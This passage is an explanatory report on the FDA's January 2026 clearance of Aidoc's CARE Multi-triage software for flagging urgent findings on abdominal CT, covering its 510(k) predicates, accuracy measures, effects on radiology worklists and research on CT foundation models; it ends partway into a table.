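# The FDA's January 2026 clearance of Aidoc's foundation-model tool for flagging 14 urgent findings on abdominal CT

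## The clearance and the background needed to understand it

CARE Multi-triage is software that searches CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for signs of urgent conditions such as appendicitis and bowel obstruction. When it finds them, it alerts hospital staff so that a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) can read the scan sooner. Aidoc, a medical AI company from Tel Aviv, makes the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software as a medical device, cleared it for sale on 7 January 2026, and Aidoc announced the decision on 21 January.

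The FDA's decision letter (FDA, 2026) lists the tool under its full name, "BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body", and the file number K252970. The decision covers 11 findings. The number 14 comes from the company's announcement (Aidoc, 2026), because Aidoc sells those 11 in one workflow with three for which it already had clearance. Some of the trade press confused the two numbers. For example, *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* (Hall, 2026) described the newly cleared software as having 14 cleared indications, the regulatory term for findings the software may look for.

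CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine) is Aidoc's foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Aidoc calls the decision the first FDA clearance of ten or more acute findings that run on a single such model. Its main argument to hospitals is that picking out urgent scans gets patients care faster when emergency departments are crowded and scans pile up. Software that detects appendicitis accurately doesn't necessarily lead to earlier surgery, so accuracy and time saved need separate evidence.

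### The 14 findings

| Finding | What it is | Why time matters | In the January decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intestinal ischemia and/or pneumatosis | Too little blood reaching the bowel; gas in the bowel wall, which can be a sign of dying tissue | Bowel can die within hours | Yes |
| Small bowel obstruction | A blockage of the small intestine, often from scar tissue | An emergency if the blockage also cuts off the blood supply | Yes |
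| Large bowel obstruction | A blockage of the colon, often from a tumor | The colon can stretch until it bursts | Yes |
| Appendicitis | An inflamed appendix | It can burst, though surgery within a day is usually soon enough if it has not | Yes |
| Diverticulitis | Inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon | Mild cases often heal at home; a hole in the colon is an emergency | Yes |
| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | A pocket of pus | Infection can spread to the blood | Yes |
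| Obstructive renal stone | A kidney stone that blocks the flow of urine | Very painful, and dangerous if the trapped urine is infected | Yes |
| Spleen injury | A tear or bruise, usually from an accident | Can bleed heavily, sometimes days later | Yes |
| Liver injury | The same, in the liver | Can bleed heavily | Yes |
| Kidney injury | Physical damage to the kidney, as distinct from kidney failure | Can bleed, though most cases heal without surgery | Yes |
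| Pelvic fracture | A broken pelvis | After a car crash the bleeding can kill; after a fall in old age it seldom does | Yes |
| Aortic dissection | A tear in the inner wall of the aorta, the body's main artery | Can kill within hours | No |
| Intra-abdominal free gas | Gas outside the bowel, often from a hole in the stomach or bowel | Leaking contents cause severe infection | No |
| Large aortic aneurysm | A bulge in the aorta | Often silent until it ruptures, and then frequently fatal | No |

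The last row is uncertain. It follows Aidoc's product page, *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*. Awesome Capital's *AI Model FDA-Cleared to Triage 14 Conditions* (2026), a blog's repost of a Medscape article from the week of the announcement, instead lists "abdominal aortic measurement" as the third item. Aidoc does have such a tool, described in its *BriefCase-Quantification of Abdominal Aortic Measurement (M-AbdAo-02-RT)*. According to the FDA record, the agency cleared it in May 2024 as image-processing software, a different category from triage. Clearance to flag large aortic aneurysms came only after the January announcement. The FDA's letter (2026) is dated 26 March, while the database entry, RegDataLab's *510(k) K253578*, gives 26 February. So on 21 January the 14 seem to have been 13 findings that Aidoc's software could flag, plus one measurement.

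Of the other two, the FDA (2025) cleared the current aortic dissection tool on 30 May 2025. Flagging of free gas dates back to June 2020, according to Innolitics' *K193298*, and the FDA (2025) cleared an updated version on 6 November 2025.

The findings differ greatly in how much harm an hour's delay does. After a sudden, complete blockage of the main artery to the gut, the bowel begins to die irreversibly in roughly six hours. The patient has usually spent some of that time getting to the hospital, so another hour on a radiologist's list is a serious loss. A patient with uncomplicated diverticulitis (no hole, no abscess) may go home with painkillers and perhaps antibiotics, and for her an hour's delay means more discomfort and a hospital bed occupied for longer. The permitted use lists "diverticulitis" without separating mild from severe cases. In the summary that accompanies the FDA letter,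 Aidoc wrote that each indication is "independently time-sensitive" but did not estimate how many hours matter for each.

### How an emergency scan waits

Abdominal and pelvic CT is the most common kind of CT in the United States, with over 20 million exams a year. That figure comes from a rival of Aidoc, as reported in AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device*.

A typical case starts when someone comes to the emergency department with abdominal pain. A physician examines the patient, orders a CT and assigns the order a priority. The wait for the scanner alone can then take hours. *Root Cause Analysis of Delayed Emergency Department Computed Tomography Scans* describes a project in which a hospital team cut the time from order to completed scan from 5.8 hours to 4.6. Triage software doesn't affect any of these steps because it needs a finished scan.

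Once the scan is done, the images go to the hospital's archive and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist opens it, reads it, writes a report and, if the finding is critical, phones the emergency physician. Researchers call the time from scan to report the turnaround time. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) measured it from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report, while other researchers measure it from when the scan enters the queue. After the report, the patient may have to wait again, for a surgeon or an operating room, for example. Triage software affects only the time a finished scan waits to be opened.

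How long that is depends on the order of reading. The simple account, and the one Aidoc gives, is that radiologists read emergency scans first-in, first-out, so a scan with dying bowel waits behind whatever arrived before it. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) starts from the same account but adds an exception: the most urgent cases already cut in ahead of the queue. A trauma team with a bleeding patient on the scanner table often has a radiologist looking at the images as they appear, and a software alert about the spleen would then add little. For everyone else, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, the emergency physician's label usually sets the order, and the label does not always match what the scan turns out to show. The physician assigns it before anyone has seen inside the patient. Labels also lose their force when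 physicians use the top one for everything, which is Aidoc's complaint on its product page: "When everything is STAT, nothing is prioritized." (STAT is hospital shorthand for "immediately".)

Suppose a radiologist working alone has just opened the first of seven scans, each of which takes ten minutes to read, when an eighth arrives that shows appendicitis. Read in order, the eighth scan waits 70 minutes. If the software flags it at once and the radiologist reads it next, it waits ten. The six scans it passed each wait ten minutes longer, so the total waiting time is unchanged. The new order is worthwhile if those six patients can safely wait, but the flag saves no time if no other scans are waiting.

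Sometimes one of the six cannot safely wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) points to two groups at risk: patients whose finding the software misses, and patients with an urgent condition that no software on the site looks for. Acute pancreatitis, for example, is not among Aidoc's 14 findings, although it is one of the seven in the rival product that AuntMinnie reported on. CARE Multi-triage does not flag a scan that shows only pancreatitis, so flagged scans may be read before it.

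Aidoc also aims the product at outpatient scans, which can wait far longer to be read than emergency ones. A flag for an unexpected finding such as free gas could therefore help an outpatient more than a patient in the emergency department. But urgent findings should also be rarer among outpatients, so a larger share of flags would probably be false alarms.

### Triage, diagnosis and report drafting

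FDA's *Product Classification* narrowly defines triage software as software that identifies or prioritizes time-sensitive images for review and gives no other information from its analysis. It also may not mark a spot on the original image or remove scans from the queue, according to the regulation's wording in Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software*. In practice, the radiologist gets a notice such as "suspected appendicitis" with a small, low-quality preview. She still has to open the full scan and decide. If the software flags nothing, she still reads the scan, in its normal turn.

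Other radiology software does more than triage. The American College of Radiology distinguishes software for triage, detection (which points to a suspicious area), diagnosis (which helps to characterize what is there), and detection and diagnosis combined. Software that gives a doctor more information can also mislead her more, so the evidence requirements are stricter. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, says that manufacturers of diagnostic software should run both a standalone test, which checks the software's output by itself, and a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with its help. Aidoc's evidence on the accuracy of CARE Multi-triage came from a standalone test.

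Aidoc is also developing First Read, a tool that analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). It would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). A draft report could shorten the time a radiologist spends reading a scan, whereas a triage flag only changes when the scan is read.

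### What "cleared" means

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and triage software is in the middle one, class II. To sell most new class II devices, a company files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after a section of US law. The company names a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. According to FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*, that means as safe and effective as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that the devices are substantially equivalent, it clears the new one.

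Aidoc's predicate for the 11 abdominal findings was its own tool for aortic dissection, whose predicate was an earlier version of the same tool. A chain of predicates can begin with a device authorized through *de novo*, a separate route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The FDA authorized the first triage software, a product for strokes, this way in 2018.

Approval differs from clearance. It requires a premarket approval application, which the FDA calls its most stringent type, and the company must supply enough valid scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA starts from that evidence instead of a comparison with a device already on sale. News reports often confuse the two words. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears 11 new indications for Aidoc's triage solution* uses the right one in its headline but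 later refers to a "new approval". For the clearance of CARE Multi-triage, Aidoc tested the software on stored scans and timed how fast it sent alerts, but did not have to show that any patient was treated sooner.

Aidoc's publicity uses a third term, "Breakthrough Device". The FDA gives this designation to promising devices for serious conditions. It gives the company closer contact with reviewers and priority review, but not permission to sell the device. CARE Multi-triage received the designation on 7 August 2025, five months before clearance. First Read received it in June 2026 and was still uncleared then.

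### The accuracy measures

For each finding, software of this kind gives a scan a score and flags the scan if the score is above a threshold, called the operating point. If 10 of 100 scans show appendicitis, the prevalence, or share of scans with the finding, is 10%. The software might flag 9 of those 10 scans and also 9 of the 90 without appendicitis.

Suppose the software reads 100 scans, 10 of which show appendicitis, and flags 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Its sensitivity, the share of scans with the finding that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of scans without the finding that it leaves unflagged, is also 90% (81 of 90). Lowering the operating point, the score at which the software flags a scan, might catch the tenth appendicitis but add nine false alarms. Sensitivity would then be 100% and specificity 80%. A hospital most worried about missed cases and one with too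 many alerts could reasonably choose different operating points for the same software.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one scan that shows appendicitis and one that does not, in which the scan with appendicitis has the higher score. With 10 scans that show appendicitis and 90 that do not, there are 900 pairs. If the scan with appendicitis scores higher in 864 of them, the AUC is 864/900, or 0.96. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A high AUC means that good operating points exist, but a hospital runs the software at one threshold, and the errors it sees depend on that threshold.

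None of these figures tells a radiologist how far to trust a flag. For that she needs the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. At the original threshold the software raised 18 flags and 9 were right, so the value is 50%, from software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It depends heavily on prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

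Aidoc tested CARE Multi-triage on scan sets in which roughly half the scans were positive for each finding, far more than a hospital would see. The rarer a finding is, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. Software that is right in 90% of its flags when half the scans show appendicitis would be right in about 16% if only 2% did.

Aidoc's stroke software is a real example. In a file that the FDA (2026) published with a May 2026 clearance, its sensitivity for blocked brain arteries on one type of head scan was 81.4% and its specificity was 85.5%, but its positive predictive value was 38.4%. By the formula above, these figures imply a prevalence of about 10%. At that prevalence, more than six in ten flags would be false alarms.

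## The FDA file: what the software may do and what it was compared with

Most of what the public can learn about how CARE Multi-triage works comes from one document, which contains the FDA's decision letter, a page setting out the permitted use, and a 23-page summary by Aidoc. The letter gives the FDA's conclusion but no reasons, and the agency does not routinely publish its reviewers' notes on a 510(k). The document is therefore authoritative on what Aidoc may sell and for which patients. Its explanation of how the software works, and why it counts as equivalent to an older product, is Aidoc's own account, which the FDA found good enough to clear the device.

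Aidoc's account contains at least one mistake. Its conclusion describes both the new software and its predicate as tools for "incidental pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung found on a scan done for another reason, but neither tool is meant to detect that. The same words appear in the same place in Aidoc's summaries for two other products, from November 2025 and February 2026, so they are presumably left over from an older filing. The mistake doesn't affect the test results, but it suggests that nobody at the company or the agency read the conclusion very closely.

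### From the scanner to the alert

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a CT that shows a blocked small intestine and gas in the bowel wall. The images go to the hospital's archive and join the worklist as usual. Meanwhile, a program called the image communication platform fetches the exam, removes the patient's identity and uploads the images to a cloud server. The software analyzes only images whose metadata (labels stored with the scan, such as body part and slice thickness) match Aidoc's preset criteria, which the summary does not list. If someone labels a scan wrongly, the software may skip it, and to the radiologist a skipped scan may look much like one the software checked without flagging anything.

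For this patient the software should send two flags, one for small bowel obstruction and one for ischemia and/or pneumatosis, because it reports each suspected finding separately. Each flag has its own preview, a compressed grayscale copy of a slice the software picked as representative. The preview has no arrow or circle, and its caption reads "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The alert appears in a desktop application.

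In Aidoc's test, the software took an average of 45 seconds from fetching an exam to delivering the alert to the desktop. Aidoc timed only the correct flags. The figure excludes the time a radiologist takes to notice the alert, finish the current scan and open the new one. In a busy department, that delay largely determines whether the patient benefits, but the file contains no measurement of it.

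Aidoc doesn't describe any ranking among the flags either. Suspected dying bowel and suspected diverticulitis produce the same kind of alert, labeled with a different finding. A radiologist with four flagged scans therefore has to decide which to read first, though she is well placed to do so.

### The limits of the permitted use

Aidoc may sell the software for use on CT images of the chest, abdomen and/or pelvis in patients aged 18 and over. The age limit makes the clearance of little use to children's hospitals. It also excludes many people with appendicitis, the best-known condition on the list, which is most common between the ages of about 10 and 30.

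For all 11 findings, the software may be used on scans with or without contrast, a dye that makes blood vessels and organs stand out. Doctors usually look for kidney stones without contrast, while a torn spleen can be hard to see without it. According to a footnote in the summary, Aidoc included both kinds of scan in its test "as applicable to indication-specific inclusion criteria", but the footnote does not list those criteria. The public file does not show how well the software spots a liver tear, for example, on a scan without contrast.

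The software is intended for hospital networks and trained specialists, who may not use its output for diagnosis. Whoever receives an alert is still responsible for viewing the full images. Aidoc says the software does not "de-prioritize" cases, meaning that it moves none down the worklist, but a scan still waits longer when others are moved ahead of it.

### The regulation and its special controls

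Triage software has its own regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, which began when the FDA authorized Viz.ai's stroke product, ContaCT, in February 2018. ContaCT searches CT scans for a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. The FDA authorized it through a *de novo* decision, which creates a new device category. Later products can enter that category through a 510(k) if they meet its "special controls", the requirements that the FDA writes for that type of device.

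The manufacturer of triage software must describe the software's algorithms in detail, including their known limitations, and run a standalone test. The test scans must include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of scanner to estimate performance in each. The labeling must warn of situations where the software may fail. The manufacturer must also show that the device provides "effective triage". One example in the regulation is a shorter time until the chosen clinicians review the prioritized images.

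This last control comes closest to addressing whether patients are better off. Viz.ai met it with a study in which its software alerted a specialist more than 50 minutes sooner, on average, than the usual process did. Aidoc's summary for CARE Multi-triage has no such comparison. Aidoc writes instead that the device's accuracy and alert speed together establish "preemptive triage in the range of several minutes". A fast alert makes an earlier review possible, but when the review happens depends on the worklist and the people working through it. The FDA evidently accepted this evidence as enough for the regulation, since it cleared the device, but the evidence is not a measurement of the time a hospital would save.

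### The chain of predicates

Aidoc compared CARE Multi-triage with the aortic dissection tool K251406, whose own predicate is K222329. In the file that the FDA (2025) published for K251406, Aidoc also cited a rib fracture tool, K243548, as a "reference device". A company can use a reference device to support its methods, such as how to run a test, without showing that the new product is equivalent to it. The most likely reason for citing this one is the foundation model, since Aidoc announced the rib fracture tool in early 2025 as its first cleared product built on CARE.

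| File | What the software looks for | Cleared | Predicate | Reference device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K251406 | Aortic dissection | 30 May 2025 | K222329 (aortic dissection) | K243548 (rib fractures) |
| K253265 | Intra-abdominal free gas | 6 November 2025 | K193298 (free gas) | K251406 |
| K252970 | The 11 findings of CARE Multi-triage | 7 January 2026 | K251406 | None named |
| K253578 | Four findings, mostly in the chest | 26 February 2026 | K251406 | None named |
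| K261317 | Blocked arteries in the brain | 14 May 2026 | K220709 (the same) | K253578 |

The rib fracture tool also belongs to a slightly different group, which FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) calls "prioritization software for lesions" (product code QFM). The aortic dissection tool has only the general triage code, QAS. CARE Multi-triage has both, and Aidoc's summary does not explain which findings fall under which code.

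K251406 differs little from K222329. Both tools look for the same condition, and Aidoc described them as identical in most respects apart from changes in training and performance. CARE Multi-triage differs much more from K251406. It looks for 11 findings instead of one, extends the search from the aorta to the bowel, solid organs and bones, and also analyzes scans without contrast.

### Can a tool for 11 findings be equivalent to a tool for one?

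Aidoc begins its case by describing the intended use in terms of function, saying that both products flag scans so that a specialist can look at them sooner. The products flag different conditions, but Aidoc calls each of them time-sensitive. It then argues that both products raise the same question of safety and effectiveness, "namely, accurate triage of findings within the processed study", and that the standalone test answers this question for the new product.

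The best support for this reasoning is the regulation itself, which defines triage software by what it does and names no organ or disease. Under that definition, a move from one part of the body to another was unlikely to count as a new intended use. Aidoc set performance goals for each of the 11 findings and tested each separately, rather than relying on the older tool's accuracy.

Aidoc borrowed the assumption that an earlier alert helps. The assumption is easy to accept for aortic dissection and much weaker for mild diverticulitis, yet the word "time-sensitive" covers both. Aidoc used the same sentence in the filing for K253578, where one of the findings is a broken or dislocated shoulder. That injury needs prompt treatment, but an hour's delay is far less dangerous than it is with a torn aorta.

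When 11 findings can each trigger an alert, the same radiologist gets the false alarms from all of them, and correct alerts compete for her attention. A tool for one finding hardly raises this problem, so one could call it a different question of effectiveness. Aidoc could reply that many hospitals already run several single-finding tools side by side and face the same competition. That is a fair reply to the legal objection, but the practical objection remains, because clearing each tool separately doesn't test the combined stream of alerts either.

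Aidoc compares alert speeds loosely. The new software took 45 seconds on average and the aortic dissection tool took 10.7, and Aidoc calls the two times "similar". The aortic dissection tool's own predecessor took 38 seconds. According to the file that the FDA (2025) published for the free gas tool, the average fell from 264.4 seconds in the old version to 10.4 in the new one, and Aidoc described those results as comparable too. Half a minute hardly matters when scans wait an hour. But if 10 seconds and more than four minutes both count as comparable, readers can learn little from the comparison about how much time a hospital would save.

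The technical part of the argument is hard for outsiders to check. Aidoc writes that both products have modules "fine tuned from a locked foundation model", meaning that it adapted both from the same kind of base model and that they do not keep learning in use. In the comparison table of the 2025 filing, however, Aidoc described the aortic dissection tool only as an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images", the same words it used for the 2022 version. Both descriptions may be true, and the change in training that Aidoc reported in 2025 may well have been the switch to a foundation model. The FDA's reviewers could presumably confirm this from the full submission, but readers can't confirm it from the 2025 table.

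Critics have long objected to predicate chains. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process could not assure that devices were safe and effective, because it mostly compares new devices with older ones whose safety and effectiveness nobody had systematically assessed. The committee recommended replacing the process but said it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. The FDA answered that it would rather improve the 510(k) than abolish it. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the ancestry of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain,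 which they considered a safety concern.

The 2011 criticism applies only weakly here, because Aidoc's predicate was about seven months old and had undergone its own accuracy test. The concern about changing tasks applies much more, since the predicate looked for a tear in the aorta and the new tool looks for problems such as abscesses and broken bones. The new accuracy test addresses much of that concern, but it cannot show that an earlier alert is as useful for an abscess as for a torn aorta.

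### The three older findings

The other three of Aidoc's 14 findings have separate clearances with their own limits. The aortic dissection tool may analyze only contrast scans of the chest, the abdomen or both. The free gas tool is for abdominal CT in adults, with or without contrast. Aidoc retrained it for the November 2025 clearance.

In January, the aneurysm item relied on Aidoc's measuring tool, which reports the largest diameter of the abdominal aorta. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a first version on 8 November 2023, under 21 CFR 892.2050 instead of the triage regulation. The permitted use recorded by Innolitics requires a scan with contrast, excludes aortas that surgeons have already operated on, and bars doctors from basing a decision on the tool's measurement alone. A doctor who sees a diameter of six centimeters can tell that the patient has a large aneurysm, but the measurement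 is not an alert that gets the scan read sooner.

Two of the older tools, for aortic dissection and for the aortic measurement, work only on scans with contrast. When Aidoc announced the product, the permitted use therefore covered at most 12 of the 14 items on a scan without contrast. For example, a patient scanned without contrast for a suspected kidney stone would get no alert for a torn aorta.

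### Breakthrough designation and the review

The FDA granted the tool Breakthrough Device designation on 7 August 2025, almost six weeks before it received the 510(k). To qualify, a device must have the potential to treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. It must also meet at least one of four criteria: it uses breakthrough technology, it has no approved or cleared alternative, it offers significant advantages over existing alternatives, or its availability is in patients' best interest. The FDA has not published which of these criteria CARE Multi-triage met. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures FDA breakthrough designation for CT triage tool* reported the company's description of the product, which stressed reviewing many findings in parallel and relieving bottlenecks in emergency care.

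To grant a breakthrough designation, the FDA asks for a reasonable expectation that the device could do what the company hopes, since many designated products are still in development. The designation is therefore weak evidence that a product works. The law allows a product to be both a breakthrough and substantially equivalent to an older one, because the designation concerns what a device might offer patients, while equivalence is a comparison with the predicate. Aidoc said in its announcement that the clearance "validates" its foundation-model approach, but the FDA decided only that one product was substantially equivalent to another.

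The FDA received the filing on 17 September 2025, 112 days before the decision, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The decision letter gives a later date of receipt, 2 December, which is probably when Aidoc's answers to the reviewers' questions arrived. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, so 112 calendar days is not unusual.

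### Later changes to the algorithm

According to the same database entry, the tool has no authorized predetermined change control plan. Such a plan describes the changes a company intends to make to a device, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again. This is attractive to developers of AI products, who like to retrain them as they gather more data.

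Without a plan, Aidoc has to file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Aidoc initially decides for itself, using FDA guidance, whether a change meets that threshold, and it has to document smaller changes too. For example, Aidoc filed again after it retrained its aortic dissection and free gas tools. It also filed for the stroke tool that the FDA cleared in May 2026, but only to add another type of head scan, as the algorithm had not changed.

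This benefits hospitals because the software they install should stay close to the version Aidoc tested, and a significantly retrained version should come with new test results. But improvements take longer, including corrections for errors that appear only in routine use. The clearance still allows some adjustment, since Aidoc tested four operating points for each finding in addition to the default, and switching to one of these requires no retraining.

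### The chest clearance

*K253578 BriefCase-Triage*, a copy of the FDA's database entry for the next product built on CARE, gives a decision date of 26 February 2026, 101 days after the filing arrived. It again shows no authorized change plan. This product flags pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation.

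According to the FDA's (2026) file, the software may be used on adult scans of the chest, the abdomen or both, with or without contrast. The clearance therefore gave Aidoc the aneurysm alert that its abdominal product had lacked in January, and it covers more kinds of scan than the measuring tool could handle. The predicate was again the aortic dissection tool, which at least has a purpose close to aneurysm detection.

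## Foundation-model research: what shared training adds to reading CT

Aidoc says its foundation model, CARE, made it practical to look for many findings in one product. The company has published little about how CARE works, so the best evidence on whether shared training helps comes from models that academic groups have described in detail.

### How an encoder learns from CT scans

A CT scan is a block of small cubes, or voxels, each with a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis can have 512 × 512 × 768 voxels. Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pillar-0* that this is over 4,000 times the size of a standard training photograph. Their model, also named Pillar-0, is a useful example because they published its design and its weights (the numbers a network adjusts during training).

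Pillar-0 takes in an abdominal scan as a block of 384 × 384 × 384 voxels. It uses several copies of the block at different contrast settings, because bone and soft tissue show up best at different settings. It cuts the block into patches of 6 × 6 × 6 voxels, about 262,000 in all. A neural network called the encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and adjusts that list in light of the other patches. The other patches matter because gas is normal inside the bowel but an emergency just outside it. A standard network of this type compares every patch with every other and took 38.8 seconds per scan. Pillar-0 compares patches at several scales instead and took 0.2 seconds. The encoder's output is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the scan.

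Before training, those numbers mean nothing. Pretraining makes them useful, and developers do it in two main ways.

One training method needs only unlabeled scans, so a developer can use as many as it can get. *Specialty-Oriented Generalist Medical AI for Chest CT Screening* (2023) describes a network trained to predict a hidden 85% of the cubes in each scan from the other 15%. To do this well, the network has to learn what organs look like and where they usually lie.

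The other way pairs each scan with the report that a radiologist wrote about it. Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Merlin*, used it to train a model for abdominal CT at Stanford on 15,331 scans. (The journal *Nature* published the work in March 2026.) Merlin's encoder produces an embedding of the scan, and a second network produces one of the report. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For scan *i* in a batch, the quantity to be minimized is

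loss = −log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

where s_ij is the scaled similarity between scan *i* and report *j*. Merlin's batches held 18 pairs. If all 18 reports look equally likely, the fraction is 1/18 and the loss is about 2.9. If the right report gets 90% of the weight, the loss falls to about 0.1. To get there, the encoder has to represent whatever distinguishes one report from another, such as a swollen appendix. Merlin also learned to predict the diagnosis codes from each patient's hospital visit.

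### From one encoder to many findings

To build an appendicitis detector from a pretrained encoder, a developer needs scans that experts have labeled as showing appendicitis or not. The developer adds a small module that converts the encoder's embedding into a score, then either trains only the module and leaves the encoder frozen, or trains both, which is usually called fine-tuning. To build a bowel obstruction detector, the developer starts again from the same pretrained encoder with different labels.

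The older method trains a separate network for each finding. Aidoc's product chief, Reut Yalon, says in *How the CARE™ Foundation Model Will Redefine Clinical AI* that this took one to two years per product, including data collection, labeling, validation and the FDA filing. The older networks also needed experts to mark findings pixel by pixel. With CARE, she says, Aidoc builds one generic model for each type of scan and part of the body, then adapts it.

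Rare findings should gain most from pretraining. If a developer has 5,000 scans with diverticulitis but only 200 with dying bowel, a network trained from scratch has to learn from those 200 both what bowel looks like and how dying bowel differs. A pretrained encoder already represents normal bowel, so it can use the 200 scans to learn the difference. But a finding that is rare among labeled scans is usually rare among the pretraining scans too, so the encoder may represent the anatomy well but have trained on very few examples of the disease.

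### What Aidoc has disclosed about CARE

Aidoc announced the first version, CARE1, in late 2024 after 18 months of work. It said it had trained the model on "millions of exams", only a fraction of the data it holds. The first product to use the model was Aidoc's rib fracture tool, which was retrained "with the addition of a pre-training layer". The FDA cleared the retrained tool on 11 December 2024, 26 days after receiving the filing. The clearance was through a "Special" 510(k), a quicker route for changes to a company's own device.

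Aidoc's descriptions of CARE's training data are unclear. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc adds $150M to coffers*, the company said it had developed CARE on scans, health records and lab reports, but Yalon describes models that take in records and lab results as something for the future. Both can be true if CARE works like Merlin, which learned from reports and diagnosis codes but needs only a scan once it is trained. Yalon also says that CARE uses "self-supervised learning", which usually means learning from unlabeled scans, though some researchers also use the term for matching scans with reports.

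In the January 2026 file, Aidoc told the FDA that it had fine-tuned both the new tool and its aortic predicate from a "locked" foundation model, though the predicate's own 2025 file doesn't mention one. "Locked" means that the model doesn't keep learning in use, but it could also mean that Aidoc froze the encoder during fine-tuning, in which case one encoder could serve all 11 findings. The comparison table calls the new product a "multi-triage module" and the predicate a "single-triage module", but the new product could still be either one network with 11 outputs or several separately tuned networks.

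Aidoc has not disclosed CARE's size or architecture, how many abdominal scans it was trained on, or how many labeled scans were used for each finding. Aidoc has a general explainer on its website about transformers, the type of network behind most foundation models, but does not say there that CARE is one. In 2024, the company announced preliminary internal results on accuracy and said that CARE "may surpass" its existing algorithms.

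The claim of faster development has more support. *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection* (Shryock, 2025) reported that models like CARE1 cut development from years to weeks. That can't include regulatory review, since the FDA took 112 days to review CARE Multi-triage alone. But Aidoc got 11 findings cleared in one filing and another four findings cleared seven weeks later, which would have been a remarkable pace if each finding took one to two years to develop. Several teams working in parallel on older technology might have achieved some of that speed.

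### Pretrained models against models without pretraining

The cleanest test of pretraining is to train the same network twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) reports this test for CT-FM, an open model with about 77 million weights that was pretrained on roughly 148,000 unlabeled scans. The task was similar to triage and involved telling abnormal head scans from normal ones. On a dataset of over 9,000 labeled scans, the AUC was 0.836 with pretraining and 0.802 without. On 491 scans from a separate dataset, it was 0.794 with pretraining and 0.767 without, and the confidence intervals overlapped considerably.

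Those gains are real but modest. On the first dataset, the network correctly ranked 34 more pairs of scans in every 1,000. It had thousands of labeled scans to learn from, so it probably needed pretraining less.

Merlin's advantage was much larger. Blankemeier and colleagues compared it with 3D networks trained from scratch or pretrained on images alone. On a set of abdominal findings, those networks had F1 scores about 41% lower than Merlin's. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score from 0 to 1.) Some of that gap may be due to the test's labels, which came from radiology reports. Merlin had trained on thousands of reports from the same hospital, so it had received far more of the relevant supervision than the other networks.

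The researchers found that the reports accounted for most of the benefit, with diagnosis codes adding little. Image-only pretraining has improved since then, so the finding doesn't rule it out. In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026), an encoder trained on scans alone matched or beat four recent CT foundation models on a broad range of tasks, even with its weights frozen. In the same experiments, simple classifiers did better than models that write reports, even when both used the same encoder. That result makes Aidoc's choice of separate yes-or-no outputs for triage look sensible.

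Pillar-0 was trained on 42,990 abdominal and pelvic scans paired with reports. Agrawal and colleagues then tested it on 14,230 others from the same university hospital system in San Francisco. Its average AUC was 0.864, against 0.779 for the runner-up, Google's MedGemma, which processes a scan slice by slice. The comparison was between foundation models, so it doesn't show whether a separate network for each finding would have done worse.

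The Pillar-0 lung cancer experiment is more useful for judging what pretraining adds. Researchers fine-tuned Pillar-0 to predict lung cancer from a screening scan and compared it with Sybil, an established model built only for that purpose. For cancer within a year, the AUC rose from 0.915 with Sybil to 0.945 with Pillar-0 on 6,282 scans from the trial that supplied the training data. It rose from 0.859 to 0.908 at a hospital in Boston and from 0.951 to 0.968 at one in Taiwan, neither of which had contributed training scans. Pretraining may not account for all of the improvement, because the two models also have different architectures.

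### Do scarce labels make pretraining more valuable?

Researchers usually test this by training on a small part of a labeled dataset, then on more of it, and checking whether the pretrained model's lead shrinks.

| Task | Comparison | Lead with few labels | Lead with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
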